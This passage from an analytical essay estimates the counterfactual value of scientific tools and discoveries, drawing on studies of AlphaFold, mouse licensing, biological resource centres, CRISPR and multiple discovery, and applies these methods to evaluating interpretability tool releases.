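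The solved proteins had each attracted roughly 9 to 18 times as many papers as the unsolved ones, so there was no reason to expect both groups to gain the same number. Hill and Stein instead assumed that, without AlphaFold, both would have changed by the same percentage. Their basic equation is

log(expected papers) = α + λ × unsolved + τ × after + κ × unsolved × after

Here "unsolved" is 1 for proteins without an experimental structure and 0 for the others, and "after" is 1 from 2022 onwards. κ measures the rise in papers on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. When Hill and Stein divided each paper equally among the proteins it covered, κ was 0.201, a relative rise of about 22% (e^0.201 ≈ 1.22). Other ways of counting gave 16% and 25%, and the gap widened to between 35% and 40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, which makes it more plausible that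 they would have continued to do so without AlphaFold.

This rise is only relative. In the same calculation, the number of recorded papers per year fell by about 39% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones. Much of the fall may be due to the time the database's curators take to add new papers. If this delay reduces both counts by the same proportion, the comparison still holds. But if curators add papers about little-studied proteins sooner, part of the 22% is due to their choices rather than biologists' choices.

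Another problem is that AlphaFold may affect research on the solved proteins too. A biologist who starts work on an unsolved protein because of AlphaFold may stop working on a solved one. This adds a paper to one group and removes one from the other, so the gap between them grows by two papers.

We can work out how much this matters from the averages that Hill and Stein report. Before the release, about 44% of the papers concerned unsolved proteins. If every extra paper was additional research, a relative rise of 22% means that AlphaFold increased the total number of papers by about 10%. If biologists only moved between proteins, it means that about 5% of papers changed subject and the total did not rise. The true effect could lie anywhere between these two cases, and we cannot determine where by comparing proteins.

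Hill and Stein used citations to check whether AlphaFold was responsible. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited it about 50% more often than papers about solved ones. This supports their explanation, but the citation rate is puzzlingly low. A relative rise of 35% by 2024 would mean that between a seventh and a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins were about those proteins because of AlphaFold, depending on how much research had moved from solved proteins. Fewer than 3% of those papers cited it. Even if only a third of users cited AlphaFold, most of the gap would remain. Some biologists may have chosen a protein after glancing at its predicted shape, or followed up a result from someone else who used AlphaFold. Or something else may have drawn attention to unsolved proteins at about the same time.

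Two further comparisons point in the same direction as the main result. Google DeepMind's database left out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein compared short unsolved proteins that received a prediction with even shorter ones that did not. Research on those with predictions grew far more, but the uncertainty range for 2024 runs from a twofold to a 200-fold increase, so this is evidence that an effect exists but not of how large it is. Sun and colleagues compared papers that used information about protein structure with papers that mentioned genes but did not use it. By 2025, the first group had shifted towards genes without experimental structures by about 5 percentage points more than the second, though this too could be research that moved from elsewhere.

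Hill and Stein found no corresponding rise in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. Biologists may first have to learn what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 22% to a rise of 34%, so drug research may have responded as strongly as basic research did. The count also excludes the many tests that companies keep private.

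### Did biologists choose newer proteins?

AlphaFold predicts some proteins more confidently than others, which allows another comparison. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) measured each protein's coverage, the share of it that AlphaFold predicts with reasonable confidence, and tested whether experimental structures became more common for proteins with high coverage. They estimate that a fully covered protein received 41% more deposited structures than one with no coverage, but almost no proteins have zero coverage. The difference between the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage was 14%.

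The increase came from additional structures of proteins that biologists had already solved. First structures of proteins did not become more common, and structures with a new kind of fold became less common. This is compatible with the flat total in Hill and Stein's data, because a comparison between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins cannot show whether the field's total output rose.

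The 41% also depends heavily on statistical adjustments. In the unadjusted data, total deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold covers least. Mohnen and Gans attribute this partly to improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen proteins that works well for large proteins and those in cell membranes, which AlphaFold tends to predict less confidently. They adjusted for protein size, location in cell membranes and several other features. That is reasonable, but the sign of the result then depends on whether they separated the effects of the two technologies correctly.

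Sun and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about novel proteins. They call a protein novel if nobody had deposited a structure from its group of similar proteins more than a year earlier. The share of experimental work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier decline had continued at the same rate.

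The findings of Sun and colleagues are difficult to reconcile with those of Mohnen and Gans, even though the two studies use different baselines. Both could be right if better microscopes had helped biologists to study novel proteins of every kind, because the share could then have stopped falling even while AlphaFold drew effort towards familiar ones. But Sun and colleagues found that the decline stopped mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts well.

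Sun and colleagues also report that papers citing AlphaFold covered 38% more novel proteins than other papers from the same period. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a prediction is most useful to researchers who have no similar structure to start from. Researchers with novel proteins would therefore cite AlphaFold more often even if it had not influenced which proteins they chose. It is still unclear whether AlphaFold led biologists to solve more new proteins or fewer.

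### What the results contribute to the formula

The bracketed expression in the formula, d(v − w) + (1 − d)c, is the gain from projects that depend on the tool plus the effort saved on the others. Each AlphaFold study provides evidence for only part of the formula.

| Evidence | What it compares | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citations for methods, from Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Nothing | n |
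| Structures per researcher, from Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Adopters with similar researchers | A mixture of d and c, probably too high |
| Total structures, from Hill and Stein | The field before and after | Whether d is large enough to raise total output |
| Starting models, from Hill and Stein | Structures with and without a solved relative | c |
| Other protein papers, from Hill and Stein | Unsolved with solved proteins | n × d, for papers that are new or have changed subject |
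| Deposits by coverage, from Mohnen and Gans | Well-predicted with poorly predicted proteins | n × d, for experimental structures |

If a biologist chose a different subject because of AlphaFold, the resulting paper counts as dependent on the tool and contributes to the relative rise of 22%. But AlphaFold has added no value through that paper if it is worth no more than the one the biologist would otherwise have written.

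The difference v − w could be positive or negative. Biologists had concentrated on the solved proteins partly because many of them are important in disease, so a paper about a neglected protein might be worth less. But the hundredth paper about a famous protein probably adds less than the second paper about an obscure one. Hill and Stein mention an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, and that approved drugs target only about 15% of these. They also mention work suggesting that researchers neglect the rest largely out of habit. This makes a positive v − w plausible, but nobody has measured the difference for the papers that AlphaFold prompted.

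None of these studies estimates T, the replacement delay, which here means how long biologists would have waited for another tool of similar quality.

### Using the same designs in interpretability

An evaluator could study Gemma Scope in much the same way. Many open models of similar size to Gemma 2 had no comparable set of SAEs, so the evaluator could compare the growth in interpretability papers about Gemma 2 with the growth in those about the other models, using trends from before Gemma Scope's release as a check.

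Research that moves from elsewhere would probably be a bigger problem in interpretability than it is for proteins. Two proteins do different jobs in the body, so it matters which one a biologist studies. Many interpretability researchers want to learn about language models in general and can choose whichever model has the best tools. If someone switches from a Llama model to Gemma 2 because the SAEs are free, the switch counts as a gain for Gemma 2 and a loss for Llama, but the field may learn nearly the same thing either way. In that case, w is close to v in the formula.

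It would be more informative to count studies of a particular type across all models, such as those that trace a model's answer through individual features. Researchers switching between models could not raise this count, although researchers giving up other methods still could. Published code shows which SAEs a project loaded, so it would help in the same way as the starting models that crystallographers record. The evaluator would then need to ask some of the researchers who used the released SAEs whether, without them, they would have trained their own, used an older method or chosen another question. Unlike a count of users, their answers would help to distinguish projects where the release saved effort from those that depended on it.

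## What happened when biologists got easier access to tools

AlphaFold 2 became free to use almost as soon as biologists learned how well it worked, so studies of it cannot separate the value of its existence from the value of access to it. Some older tools in biology, such as certain cell lines and mice, were described in papers years before a transfer or an agreement made them easy for other laboratories to get. Economists have used these transfers and agreements to estimate how much difference access makes.

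### Materials that moved to a public collection

A biologist who wants to build on someone else's experiment often needs the same cells, microbes or DNA. The original laboratory may ask for co-authorship in return for sharing them, or may have abandoned its collection. Biological resource centres are public collections that check such materials, preserve them and send them to other scientists. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, measured how a paper's citations change when its materials enter one of these centres.

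Furman and Stern studied materials that entered a collection years after the original paper. Simply comparing papers whose materials are in a collection with papers whose materials are not would be misleading, because people are more likely to deposit the materials behind important work. In an earlier version of the study, *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2006), they explain that deposits often happen for reasons unrelated to the materials themselves. A paper is the same before and after its materials are deposited, so its quality cannot explain a sudden rise in citations. Furman and Stern also needed a comparison group, because citations rise and fall over a paper's life and the change might be due to its age.

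MIT News' *How research goes viral* describes a study by Furman and Stern of 108 papers whose research materials had moved suddenly from less accessible collections to the American Type Culture Collection in Virginia, the largest centre of its kind. They compared these papers with 108 similar ones whose materials became no easier to obtain. Citations to the first group rose by between 57% and 135% after the transfer.

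In an earlier study, *A Penny for your Quotes?*, Furman and Stern (2007) estimated that papers with transferred materials had 2.08 times as many citations as the comparison papers for reasons unrelated to the transfer, and that the transfer multiplied their citations by a further 1.91. A comparison made only after the transfer would have shown about a fourfold difference, and readers might have credited the collection with all of it. The rise in citations did not begin before the transfer, which suggests that growing interest in the materials did not cause the transfer.

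Some of the effect may come from trust in the materials rather than easier access to them. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, researchers discovered that HeLa cells, which all descend from one patient's tumour, had contaminated dozens of supposedly different cell lines. A collection that verifies its materials protects users against such mistakes. Citations rose by 116% for papers in lesser-known journals and by 70% for those in leading journals. MIT News suggests that this is perhaps because readers had more doubts about the lesser-known work. A service that distributed materials without verifying them might have had a smaller effect.

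Furman and Stern also roughly estimated costs. American university biology departments in the 1980s spent $2,400 to $4,200 on research per citation. Adding a material to a collection cost about $10,000 and brought 8 to 37 extra citations over five years, depending on the comparison group, so each extra citation cost $271 to $1,238. That is 2 to 9 times cheaper than the lower university figure and 3 to 15 times cheaper than the higher one. The published article's estimate of a tenfold saving is within this range, but it requires fairly favourable assumptions.

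The saving applies only to the next dollar a funder spends. A deposit is cheap because somebody has already paid for the experiment that produced the material. A funder who moved its whole budget from experiments to deposits would soon have nothing new to deposit. On the other hand, a five-year count misses materials that become important much later. Thomas Brock discovered the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* in Yellowstone National Park in 1967, sixteen years before Kary Mullis conceived the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that came to depend on an enzyme from this bacterium.

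### Mice under licence

Developing a new line of engineered mice in the 1990s took at least 18 months, so biologists had good reason to want an existing one. Patents covered all three main methods of engineering mice. The knock-out method deletes a gene, the Onco method inserts one that makes the mouse prone to cancer, and the Cre-lox method switches genes off in chosen tissues. The University of Utah did not enforce its patent on knock-out mice, but the chemical company DuPont controlled the other two methods and set strict terms. Very few laboratories signed its agreement, which required them to report to DuPont every year, limit how they shared mice with colleagues, and give the company a share of any commercial product that resulted.

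In July 1998, the US National Institutes of Health reached an agreement with DuPont that gave academics free use of Cre-lox mice under a simple licence. A similar agreement for Onco mice followed a year later. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, would distribute both kinds.

In *Of Mice and Academics* (2009), Murray, Aghion and colleagues used these agreements as a natural experiment. They linked 2,171 types of mice to the papers that first described them, and followed 432,083 citations to those papers up to 2006. The agreements affected 28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco mice. The researchers compared these with 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 with spontaneous mutations, which had been easy to get all along. Biologists who use a mouse customarily cite the paper that introduced it, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off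 new research avenues?* (2016), so citations are a better record of use here than they are for software.

Citations to the affected mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The rise averaged 22% in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period and 43% in later years. Murray and colleagues then separated new citations from familiar ones, counting a citation as new if its author, institution, keyword or journal had never before appeared in a citation to that mouse.

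| What they compared | Change if new to the mouse | Change if already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +37.9% | +13.5% (not significant) |
| Institution | +26.9% | +12.7% |
| Keywords | +26.0% | −7.5% (not significant) |
| Journal | +38.1% | +20.1% |

So the extra citations came mostly from people who had not worked with the mouse before, and the research covered a wider range of subjects. A wider range is not necessarily better, but citations from the 50 highest-ranked journals also rose, by 41%.

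The two agreements removed different obstacles. Biologists could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, which supplied them against DuPont's wishes, but they risked legal trouble, especially if their work had commercial uses. After the agreement, citations to Onco mice in applied journals rose by 57%, with no significant change in basic research. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and after their agreement, citations to them rose by 120% in basic journals, with no change in applied ones. This pattern fits the different obstacles, although the Cre-lox estimate is based on only 28 mice.

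Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, reports a version of the analysis that allows for the possibility that the affected mice were already becoming more popular. In that version, there was almost no difference in trend before the agreements, then an immediate rise of about 15%, followed by a further relative rise of about 5% a year. The immediate rise is only weakly significant, so the evidence for a growing effect is stronger than the evidence for a sudden one.

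Some of the biologists who took up Cre-lox mice would otherwise have used knock-out mice. This hardly affects the estimate of 30%, because papers on knock-out mice received so many more citations in total. Even if every extra citation would otherwise have gone to those papers, they would have lost only about 1% of their citations. But a loss that small would be impossible to see in the data, so, as with AlphaFold, the total amount of research may not have grown.

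Researchers who cannot get a mouse usually do something else. Hughes (2012) reported the case of Larry Reiter, who studies a genetic region linked to autism and had sometimes relied on mice from other groups. When he had trouble getting newer ones, he turned to fruit flies. In the formula for a tool's value, his loss from poor access was v − w, where w is the worth of the fly research.

The published version of the study, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), also found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. Inventors who cannot charge for their inventions have less reason to make them, but academics who create mice also want other people to build on their work, and easier access helps with that. The finding is less reassuring about companies, because DuPont had already developed Cre-lox when it signed the agreement. A count of mice made with existing methods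 would not show whether the outcome discouraged another company from developing the next such method.

### CRISPR and the newcomers

CRISPR is a DNA-editing tool that scientists adapted from bacterial immune systems. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Harvard introduced it between June 2012 and January 2013, and their institutions soon gave the basic materials to Addgene, a non-profit repository. Addgene stores plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry instructions into a cell. It sold CRISPR plasmids to researchers for $65 each, according to the innovation-law blog Written Description.

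Research on editing the DNA of mammals then grew faster than similar work on bacteria and other organisms. *Technological Breakthroughs, Entry, and the Direction of Scientific Progress* (Zyontz, 2016) combined Addgene's records with publications and found that the growth came mainly from authors new to genetic engineering. Zyontz found no measurable rise in productivity among people already in the field, which surprised her because there was strong qualitative evidence that CRISPR made their work easier. Her publication data ended in 2015, so the benefit may not have had time to appear. Her later thesis, *Making the cut* (Zyontz, 2019), says more cautiously that the shift "may result mostly from entry of new authors".

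Newcomers complicate the estimate of counterfactual value because they would otherwise have worked on something else. If a cancer biologist starts editing mouse genes, the field of gene editing gains the full value v of the new project, but science as a whole gains only v − w, where w is the value of the work the biologist gave up. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to count gains to one field or to all of science. For interpretability, the two estimates could differ a lot if a tool attracts people from other areas of AI safety.

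In a second study, Zyontz and Neil Thompson matched orders for CRISPR materials to the researchers' later papers. Of 164,993 American authors in genetic engineering, 1.81% (about 3,000) ordered the materials between 2012 and 2014, according to Written Description. Only 11.3% of those (about 340) went on to publish work with CRISPR, though some of the others may have published later or correctly decided that CRISPR did not suit their problem. After the analysis controlled for researchers' quality, those near the inventors were no more likely than others to order CRISPR. But researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where CRISPR first worked in mammalian cells, were much more likely to succeed in using it in those cells.

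Anybody in the study could order the same plasmids, so the difference was probably in what people knew. In *Running with (CRISPR) Scissors*, Zyontz (2019) looked for this knowledge by counting the "external tool specialists" on research teams, scientists who knew CRISPR but had not worked on the disease in question. In a field where laboratories trade materials for co-authorship, a specialist's name on a paper might only show who supplied the tool. Here Addgene supplied it, so the specialist had presumably contributed skill. Specialists made up a larger share of authors on papers about diseases whose cells are hard to edit. Where editing was easier, teams more often learned to use CRISPR themselves.

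### Chemical probes and large machines

Two further studies cover more tools, but neither is based on a natural experiment. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011) examined nuclear receptors, a family of 48 human proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules. Biologists often study a receptor with a chemical probe, a compound that selectively activates or blocks it. By 2009, good probes were on sale for all of the 19 most-cited receptors but only 2 of the other 29.

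Popular proteins may attract toolmakers, so the causation behind this correlation could run in either direction. Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot settle the direction, but the history of the family suggests that tools affected research. Biologists found about 30 of the receptors at roughly the same time in the 1990s without knowing what they did. Companies tried to develop probes for all of them and succeeded for some. Citations to a receptor tended to rise when its probe came out. Early interest had followed links to disease, but these predicted later research less well than the availability of probes did. Still, the receptors for which chemists could find a probe may also have been easier to study in other ways.

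Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, studied tools that nobody can copy or post. They collected 310,086 papers that had used any of 88 large facilities, such as particle accelerators and powerful X-ray sources, and compared them with about 3 million other papers by the same senior authors. They counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals, and found that 37.9% of facility papers were novel, compared with 36.4% of the others. Facility papers also drew on a slightly wider range of fields overall, but a slightly narrower range in the physical sciences, which made up most of the papers.

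Comparing papers by the same author matters because facilities tend to favour scientists with strong reputations when allocating machine time. Without this restriction, the estimated link between facilities and novelty was about a quarter larger. But the comparison does not account for differences between one author's projects. A scientist probably applies to use an accelerator for unusual questions, and a committee then chooses among the proposals. The study also provides very little evidence about how much the research depended on the machines. Many of the experiments would have been impossible without them, even if their reference lists looked conventional.

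### Sharing a tool and inventing one

The studies of cell lines and mice measure the value of opening up existing tools, which is how much more research people do once a tool is easy to get. If citations rise by 30%, about 23% of the new total depends on easier access (0.3 ÷ 1.3). For the range that Furman and Stern found, the figure is between 36% and 57%. These percentages are similar to the dependence share, d, but they describe dependence on access and are based on citations instead of projects. The other 77% of citations to the mice might have depended on the invention of Cre-lox and Onco, but neither study estimates how many did.

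We cannot conclude that invention is worth more than access just because the 77% is larger, since one might have happened anyway much sooner than the other. Suppose a tool supports 100 equally valuable projects a year while its owner restricts it, and 130 once it is open. The table shows how many projects each contribution adds if an equally restricted substitute would have appeared after the first delay, and the owner would have opened the tool anyway after the second.

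| Delay without the inventor | Delay without the person who opened it | Projects added by inventing | Projects added by opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 | 300 |
| 10 years | 1 year | 1,000 | 30 |

A patent makes the case in the first row more likely, because it stops other people from offering an open version. A biologist who spent 18 months making a Cre-lox mouse could still have infringed DuPont's patent. Negotiating the agreements may therefore have been very valuable, even though the negotiators invented nothing. Nobody needed Google DeepMind's permission to train SAEs, so if Gemma Scope had been kept private, an open substitute could have appeared much sooner than one for Cre-lox mice.

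CRISPR became easily available so soon after its invention that the wave of newcomers reflects both. The chemical probes show that invention and availability also depend on each other. Chemists had published probes for many of the neglected receptors, but the compounds worked poorly in cells or were not on sale, and those receptors remained neglected. A tool that stays in its inventor's laboratory has little effect on anyone else's work, so the benefit often cannot be divided neatly between the person who invented the tool and the person who released it.

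### What carries over to interpretability

The cost estimate for biological collections is based on $10,000 per deposit, so it does not apply to interpretability tools, whose code and trained weights can be copied for almost nothing. After such a tool is released, most of the expense is in documenting it, repairing it and answering users' questions.

Engineered mice resemble trained weights more than they resemble code. A laboratory that receives a mouse gets the result of 18 months of somebody else's work, and a group that downloads Gemma Scope gets the result of a training run it probably could not have paid for. A code library mostly saves programming time. Biologists could also get around the restrictions on Cre-lox and Onco mice by sharing the mice informally or risking a breach of DuPont's terms. Outsiders have no such option when a company keeps its SAEs private, so releasing them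 could increase outside research by much more than the 30% in the mouse study.

But people still need computing power to use what they download, as Govindan and colleagues found with larger models. Work on the largest open models is more like work at a particle accelerator, where access to the machine limits who can take part. Releasing a tool for such models may mainly help groups that already have the hardware, and bring in fewer newcomers than the agreements on mice did. Neuronpedia partly avoids this problem by doing the computing for its visitors.

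Expertise is also harder to share than files. The 11.3% success rate for CRISPR is a reason to expect many more downloads of interpretability tools than completed projects, and to expect people near a tool's developers to get more out of it. The rate itself is not a forecast for interpretability, where a failed attempt may take an afternoon instead of months in a laboratory. Tools can reduce the advantage of being near the developers by including more of the necessary knowledge. Zyontz gives the example of the statistics program Stata, whose early users had to program some advanced methods themselves until later versions included them. Circuit-tracer does something similar for circuit analysis.

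Evaluators could try to repeat the late-transfer design, but suitable cases are scarce because interpretability researchers often release a tool together with the paper that describes it. They would need a method that was well known for some time before outsiders could get the code or weights. Circuit tracing nearly qualifies, since Anthropic's researchers described the method before the public code appeared. But the interval was short, and people may have written the code because the method was attracting interest. A better case would be a company that released a large batch of old internal tools for an unrelated reason, such as a change in its policy on openness.

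A rise in citations might not mean that researchers had learned more. Papers based on contaminated cell lines were cited even though the researchers had studied the wrong cells. Biologists could eventually check a cell line's identity by testing its DNA. Interpretability researchers have no equally decisive test of whether an SAE's features describe what a model is doing, so a widely used set of misleading features could lead to many citations before anyone noticed. An evaluator could sample the papers that used a newly released tool and check what fraction of their main results held up when other researchers used a different method or model. Multiplying the number of extra papers by that fraction would give a more realistic, though still rough, estimate of what the release had added.

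## Would someone else soon have made the discovery?

The value of a discovery is roughly T × f − K, so the replacement delay, T, matters as much as the yearly benefit, f. We can rarely observe T directly, because rivals usually stop or change direction once a finding is public. The best evidence comes from cases where a rival finished the work anyway.

### Merton's argument from multiples

In a multiple discovery, two or more people or teams make the same finding independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases. Robert Merton, another sociologist, later worked from 264 cases and proposed in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries that only one person made, which he called singletons, are the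 exceptions that need explaining.

One of his reasons, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, was the case of Henry Cavendish. Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them again. This is unusually good evidence because scientists who didn't know about his results had no reason to stop looking for them. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all independently pointed out over the previous century and a half that multiples occur.

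But a list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because someone who collects duplicates does not write down the discoveries that nobody duplicated. Suppose that the number of teams who would independently reach each possible finding varies at random around an average of a (a Poisson distribution). Among the findings that at least one team reaches, the share that two or more teams reach is then

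share = 1 − a·e^(−a) ÷ (1 − e^(−a))

Merton's list of 264 multiples is compatible with either a high or a low value of a. If a is 3, 84% of discoveries are multiples, and the list would come from about 310 discoveries. If a is 0.2, only 10% are multiples, and it would come from about 2,700.

Merton could reply that many singletons would have been multiples if publication had not stopped others from finishing the same work. This is probably true of some, but anyone can say it of any singleton, which makes his hypothesis very hard to disprove. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports the critics' complaint that the theory does not account for singletons and fits some discoveries more easily than others.

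Even if Merton was right, we can't work out T from his claim. The Nautilus essay *Is discovery inevitable or serendipitous* describes the sceptic who thinks that ideas are "in the air" and that somebody would have found them sooner or later. That could mean four months or forty years, and a discovery is worth far more if the delay would have been forty years.

Researchers at Binghamton University have a method that could replace hand-made lists of simultaneous discoveries. They used machine learning to map about 55 million papers and patents, placing each at two points, one for the research it built on and one for the research it inspired. They report that their measure of how far a paper redirected later work identifies simultaneous discoveries better than earlier measures. Searching the whole map would at least provide a denominator for calculating how often discoveries are simultaneous,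 though it would still miss every rival who gave up before publishing.

### Counting the rivals in structural biology

Some of those rivals appear in the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists deposit their protein structures. The data bank usually keeps a new structure confidential for two to six months and releases it at about the time of publication. If a team never publishes, the data bank releases the structure after a year. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit and release dates to find races. They counted two teams as racing if both had deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public.

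In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University studied the same enzyme bound to its partner protein. The Leiden team collected its data seven months earlier, but the Irvine team uploaded its structure first, on 27 March 2013. The Leiden team uploaded its own a week later, unaware of Irvine's result. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August, and the Leiden team reported that the two were essentially identical. Without the Irvine team, biologists would have waited about two months longer for the structure.

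Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the sample, or about 5%. For many of the other projects, biologists already knew the structure of the protein or a close relative, so the share of first structures that had a rival would be a better measure of replaceability. The data bank contains 30,153 groups of similar proteins, so there was a race for roughly 5% of groups too. That share would be somewhat higher if we could exclude groups first solved before 1999 or after 2017.

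On average, the losing team's structure became public 0.35 years, or about four months, after the winner's. The two structures were nearly equal in quality, so the loser's would have been an adequate substitute, and T for these races was about four months. We should not expect a much longer T, because Hill and Stein included only teams that had already finished.

T is unknown for the other 95%, but many of those discoveries were probably replaceable too. Some teams had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's became public. Hill and Stein found 1,778 of these early losers, compared with 979 late ones, among the races with suitable records. If that ratio is typical, a rival team had at least collected data for up to about 14% of first structures.

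The early losers released their structures 2.12 years after the winners, but this gap overstates how long the structures would have been delayed without the winners, because many early losers added further structures or studied what the protein does once they knew they had lost. They had collected their data an average of 1.6 years before losing. Late losers took about 2.05 years from collection to release, so at that pace the early losers would have needed another five or six months. They may have been slower teams, which would have made the delay longer.

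Even the 14% leaves out teams that abandoned the project before uploading anything and teams that would have started if the protein had remained unsolved. Nobody knows how many such teams there were. Hill and Stein also excluded races in which the teams finished less than two weeks apart, where the winner was most replaceable.

Proteins that teams raced to study were more important than the rest, judging by where the work was published and how often it was cited. This suggests that findings with a larger benefit (f) tend to have a shorter delay (T). An evaluator who multiplies the average delay by the average benefit will therefore overestimate what a typical discovery adds.

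Asking scientists whether they had close rivals is a poor substitute for checking records. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) reports that 877 structural biologists put the chance of a competitor beating them at 27%, when it was 3%. The question covered only the period between submitting a paper and publishing it, so early-stage rivals don't explain the overestimate. If interpretability researchers are equally anxious, they will make their findings sound more replaceable than they are, so an evaluator should ask them for rivals' names and dates.

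The 5% may also overstate how replaceable discoveries are in fields where a question has more than one good answer. Two teams that solve the same protein get nearly the same structure. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage may appear within months of each other but use different methods and settings, so neither replaces the other. Interpretability is often more like economics. Two groups that study how language models do arithmetic may choose different models, break them into different components and run different tests. Counting them as rivals because their titles are similar would underestimate what the field would have lost without either.

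### Discoveries that follow new tools

Structural biologists can race because they mostly use the same tools, determining 87% of protein structures by X-ray crystallography. Alexander Krauss, who studies scientific methods at the Spanish National Research Council and the London School of Economics, argues that tools explain most major discoveries, including those that seem lucky. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), he examined more than 750 major discoveries and found that scientists reported a moment of luck in about one in six. These discoveries usually came soon after a new tool, such as the improved microscope that revealed cells or the discharge tube that led to X-rays. Krauss concludes that other researchers with the same tool could have made them.

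If Krauss is right, a tool makes each finding built on it easier to replace. Let m be the number of relevant studies that other groups complete each year, and p the chance that any one of them makes the finding. If both stay constant, the expected delay is

T = 1 ÷ (m × p)

Suppose that a tool raises m from 4 to 80 by making the studies cheaper. These numbers are invented.

| Chance that a study makes the finding | Delay without the tool | Delay with the tool |
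|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 (an obvious question) | 2 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 160 (an obscure question) | 40 years | 2 years |

An obvious finding becomes almost worthless as an individual contribution because someone else would make it within weeks, but an obscure one is still worth making. This is consistent with protein races having been more common for important proteins.

A tool also creates new questions, which lowers p. If it leads to 20 times as many studies but spreads them over 20 times as many questions, the delay for a typical finding does not change. Structural biologists share their methods and much of their equipment, but few had a late-stage rival, probably in part because there are so many proteins to choose from. In interpretability, anyone with circuit-tracer and a set of transcoders could have looked for the features that represent years, as Govindan and colleagues did, but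 that does not mean anyone else was about to.

Krauss's evidence calls for caution because his sample includes only successful discoveries. He took all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022 and added 228 from textbook lists of the greatest scientists, as he explains in an earlier study, *Redefining the scientific method*. Tools that led to no major discovery are missing, so the sample can show that most major discoveries used a new tool, but not that most new tools lead to a major discovery. His more recent paper, *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026), has the same limitation. It covers 149 prize-winning methods and gives most attention to ten that each led to at least four later Nobel discoveries. A funder could learn little from those ten about the prospects of an ordinary tool.

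The short gap between tool and discovery may also be partly due to how Krauss defines reliance on a new tool. According to AcademicJobs' *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs*, Krauss found that 51% of the discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. But scientists use many tools of different ages, so identifying the one that made a discovery possible requires judgment. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool was recent and the scientists were the first to apply it to their problem. Looking for a recent tool behind each discovery tends to produce short gaps.

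Testing the claim about replaceability would require knowing how often other people with the tool independently made the same finding. Krauss's argument that they could have done so is plausible, but only for tools that other people had. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms in the 17th century, kept his method of making lenses secret, and comparable microscopes did not become widely available for many years. His finding was hard to replace because other people could not easily get a microscope as good as his.

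### Discoveries with no close rival

Some discoveries do seem to have been far ahead of anyone else's work. People often cite Einstein's theories of relativity as examples, but the two are very different cases. Einstein thought that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already developed much of the mathematics. General relativity, which he completed in 1915, required a kind of geometry that few physicists knew. David Hilbert came within days of Einstein in working out the equations, but arguably only because he had learned about Einstein's unfinished theory. Without Einstein, he might not have been working on the problem at all. A rival's progress shows that someone else would soon have made the discovery only if the rival did not depend on the original discoverer.

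The structure of DNA is a clearer example of a replaceable discovery. James Watson and Francis Crick knew that other scientists were close behind, perhaps by months and probably by about a year at most.

Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and other botanists did not reach them independently until 1900. The replacement delay was 34 years, but hardly anyone used the laws during that time, so f was close to zero and the long delay added little value. Similarly, Barbara McClintock found in the 1940s that some genetic elements in maize move around, but most geneticists did not accept this until molecular biologists confirmed it decades later.

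We can be confident of a long delay when people ignored a discovery, because its publication then did not stop anyone else from making it. But an ignored discovery does little good in the meantime. When people take up a discovery at once, as physicists did with general relativity, it may be enormously valuable, but we cannot see how long the next person would have taken to make it.

For those discoveries, we can look at how long the finding had been possible before someone made it. If many people could have made it, and the chance that one of them would was the same each year, the expected wait for the next discoverer equals the expected wait for the first. So if a finding had been possible for fifty years before anyone made it, somebody else was probably not about to make it. René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816, although doctors had listened to their patients' bodies since ancient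 times and could have made a simple tube long before. But a single wait is weak evidence, and the chance of discovery may rise sharply when a subject becomes fashionable.

A discovery can be hard to replace even when others would soon have found its later use. Few scientists were studying how jellyfish produce light when Osamu Shimomura isolated the green fluorescent protein that biologists now use to make other proteins visible inside cells. He had no well-known rival for that discovery. But once biologists were looking for a visible marker, several laboratories tried the protein at about the same time.

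### Simultaneous findings in interpretability

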